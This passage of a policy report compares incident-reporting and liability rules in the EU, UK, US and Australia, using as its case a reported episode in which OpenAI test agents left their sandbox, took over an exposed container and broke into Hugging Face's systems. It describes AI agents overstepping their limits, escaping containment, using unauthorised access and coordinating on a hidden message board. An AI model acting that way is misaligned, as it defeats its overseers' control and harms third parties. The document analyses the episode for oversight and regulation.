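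A provider that withholds information or obstructs an inspection can face a daily fine of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with sales of $100 billion a year, that is about $2.7 million a day, or roughly $500 million over six months. The fine does not apply to a provider that cooperates but rejects the authority's recommendations. In that case, the authority can publicise the refusal, and as a last resort national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service. Moving a large bank's systems could take years, so supervisors would probably hesitate to give that order.

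### Britain's two sets of rules

Britain has a similar system for finance. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, three regulators began overseeing AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle on 13 July 2026. The four companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Tech Monitor adds that they must test their resilience and assess themselves regularly. The oversight covers only their services to British financial firms, which remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

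The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would apply much more widely, to essential services, cloud providers, data centres and companies that manage other firms' computers. It is not yet law, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Lords will consider it again on 7 December. Even after it passes, the main duties may not take effect until about 2028, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website.

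The Bill would require providers to report a serious break-in even if it had not interrupted a service. They would also have to identify and notify the customers an incident had probably harmed. Such warnings often ask people to change their passwords, as fraudulent messages do, so Business Quarter relays an email company's advice that providers agree on a trusted channel in advance.

### Reporting deadlines

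The EU's broader cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers cloud providers along with hospitals, energy companies and many others. Each member state applies it through national law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a duty for anyone who loses control of personal data. The table sets the main deadlines beside those in Britain and the United States:

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status |
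|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it; update within 72 hours of the first report | In force |
| NIS2 | Cloud providers and other listed industries | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force through national laws |
| GDPR | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours | In force |
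| UK critical third-party rules | The four designated providers | As soon as practicable | In force |
| UK Bill | Cloud providers, data centres, essential services | First notice in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Before Parliament |
| US critical infrastructure rule | Companies in critical industries | 72 hours; 24 for ransom payments | Awaiting White House approval in November |

Most of these deadlines start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident. Kroll's *Regulatory Cliff Edge* warns that a company without proper monitoring of its agents may become aware of a breach only days or weeks after it happens. The company's report can then meet a 24-hour deadline and still be very late.

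### The United States and Australia

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but the rule that would put it into effect is still unfinished. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, missed a legal deadline of October 2025. The agency sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* notes that the final text is not public, so companies can't yet be sure whether it will cover them.

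For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Private companies can report voluntarily through a form. Since November, the form has asked whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider. Under these categories, OpenAI's agents would have looked like hackers to Hugging Face but more like insiders to OpenAI.

On 24 July, Australia's cyber agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, responded to the Hugging Face break-in by advising organisations to start agents on low-risk work, require human approval for actions with serious effects, and keep a way to interrupt agents and reverse their actions. It also advised giving agents more autonomy only as evidence of their safety improves. The notice created no duty to report, and OpenAI did not report its agent's June visit to the Medicare portal until September.

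### Who would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face stores other people's models and runs their programs, so it probably counts as a cloud provider under NIS2 for its European customers. A 2024 EU regulation counts break-ins at such providers as serious incidents if they look malicious and could cause severe disruption. The agents had a key that could delete or reboot running machines, so the incident probably qualified, even though they never used the key that way. The regulation requires only a suspicion of malice, so Hugging Face's later conclusion that nobody had meant any harm doesn't change this.

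If Hugging Face became aware of the break-in on 13 July, its early warning to a national authority would have been due on 14 July and its fuller report on 16 July, the day it told the public. Reporting the attack to the police would not have met this duty. The stolen credentials may also have counted as personal data, in which case GDPR would have required a separate report if the theft put people at risk. DORA would have applied only if a financial firm that used Hugging Face had itself suffered a major incident.

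The British Bill would set similar deadlines if it were in force and covered Hugging Face. Amendments published by the UK Parliament would have limited the definition of an incident to events likely to cause harm, excluding those merely capable of it. Under that wording, a company might not have to report intruders who could have shut down its service but chose not to. However, Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government moved towards a broader test in September.

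OpenAI's legal position is less clear. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) lists five overlapping EU laws that may apply to an agent, depending on what it does, where it operates and who uses it. NIS2 does not list AI development among the industries it covers, although an AI laboratory that sells computing services over the internet might count as a cloud provider. Even then, the law mainly covers incidents in the laboratory's own systems.

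The EU's AI Act comes closer, because it requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code that OpenAI signed in 2025 allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. But the Act does not cover models used only for research before their release, and most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model. The Act would more easily cover the commercial model that powered the rest. California's frontier AI law, as signed in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines such incidents mostly in terms of deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk.

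So Hugging Face probably had a duty to report the attack within a day, while OpenAI, whose agents broke in, may have had no clear duty to report it at all. OpenAI disclosed the attack one day after connecting it to its agents. A duty to report an agent's first escape could have mattered more. OpenAI's engineers found the agents' unauthorised account on the package server on 5 July. A 24-hour deadline would have required a report to a regulator by 6 July, the day before the tests resumed and five days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, the regulator would have needed to act very quickly, and the OpenAI leaders who could have informed it didn't know about the message board.

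### Who would have to pay

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That makes a criminal case harder, but a civil negligence claim requires only that a failure to take reasonable care caused a loss. No court appears to have decided how to divide responsibility for such an attack.

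The strongest claim would be against OpenAI, which operated the agents. Its staff saw them scanning the internal network in June and let the run continue. OpenAI could reply that it had tried to contain the agents and that they escaped through unknown flaws in another company's software. It could also argue that Hugging Face shared the blame because it had left production credentials where the workers that process strangers' files could read them. Many American states reduce damages by the victim's share of the blame. If the clean-up cost $5 million and a court held Hugging Face 20% responsible, OpenAI would owe $4 million. The claim could also fail entirely, because American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses.

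Modal, which hosted the container that the agents used as a base, has a good defence. Its isolation held, and cloud contracts usually make customers responsible for securing their own programs. Modal's position would be weaker if it had ignored a warning about the container.

Modal's customer had left a program open to the internet without a login. A court might consider this careless, but to hold the customer liable, it would also have to find that the customer owed a duty to a stranger such as Hugging Face and should have foreseen this kind of misuse. Each public case makes such misuse easier to foresee. The customer is also a victim and might have its own claim against OpenAI for taking over the container.

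New laws leave many questions of liability open. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes software producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but only individuals can claim. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* calls for stronger penalties for negligence and stricter reporting, but only for companies that carry out AI attacks for the US government, so its proposals would not cover a laboratory whose tests go wrong.

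### Should the duties be stricter?

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that many organisations depend on a few providers. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that the October 2025 cloud outage affected many financial firms at once. A small bank can't inspect AWS itself or easily switch providers, so it needs a public authority to check on its behalf. According to written evidence published by the UK Parliament, the British Bill is too weak because the government could designate a supplier as critical without giving it any basic duties.

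Incident reports could also reveal more about agents. In February 2026 the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed that these reports should state whether an autonomous system had failed in a way not seen before in that industry (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). His proposal would have covered failures that someone stopped in time. For example, other companies would have wanted to know about OpenAI's message board in May.

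Companies object to the cost and duplication of incident reporting, and the people who write the reports may also be trying to stop the attack. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. The White House's cyber director says the final US rule will fit existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Mondaq's *CISA reopens comment opportunity on cyber incident reporting requirements* lists other complaints about the proposed version, including that it would flood CISA with minor reports and collect sensitive information from victims.

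Such costs favour large providers. If compliance costs $2 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a cloud company with sales of $50 million, but 0.002% for one with $100 billion. Small providers might leave the market, which would increase concentration. DORA and Britain's critical third-party rules largely avoid this by supervising only the most important suppliers. But banks might treat designation as a seal of approval and move even more of their work to those suppliers, although the FCA stresses that designation is not authorisation.

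Extending the rules to AI developers is also contested. In October the British government proposed a new clause for its Bill to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the details would come in later regulations. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause received too little scrutiny and would give ministers broad powers to inspect foreign AI companies and make them test their models. Smith also cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States, and warns that defenders need the newest models to find flaws. Those figures suggest a real drawback, but they don't show how much of the delay is due to regulation.

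As Smith reads it, the Bill could cover a developer if an energy company or data centre used its model. OpenAI might then be covered because of its customers, whether or not its agents had attacked anyone. A much narrower duty could address the July problem directly by requiring laboratories that run tens of thousands of agents with their safeguards off to report within a day when agents leave a sandbox. Only a few laboratories run agents this way, so this would cost far less than requiring additional reports from thousands of ordinary companies.
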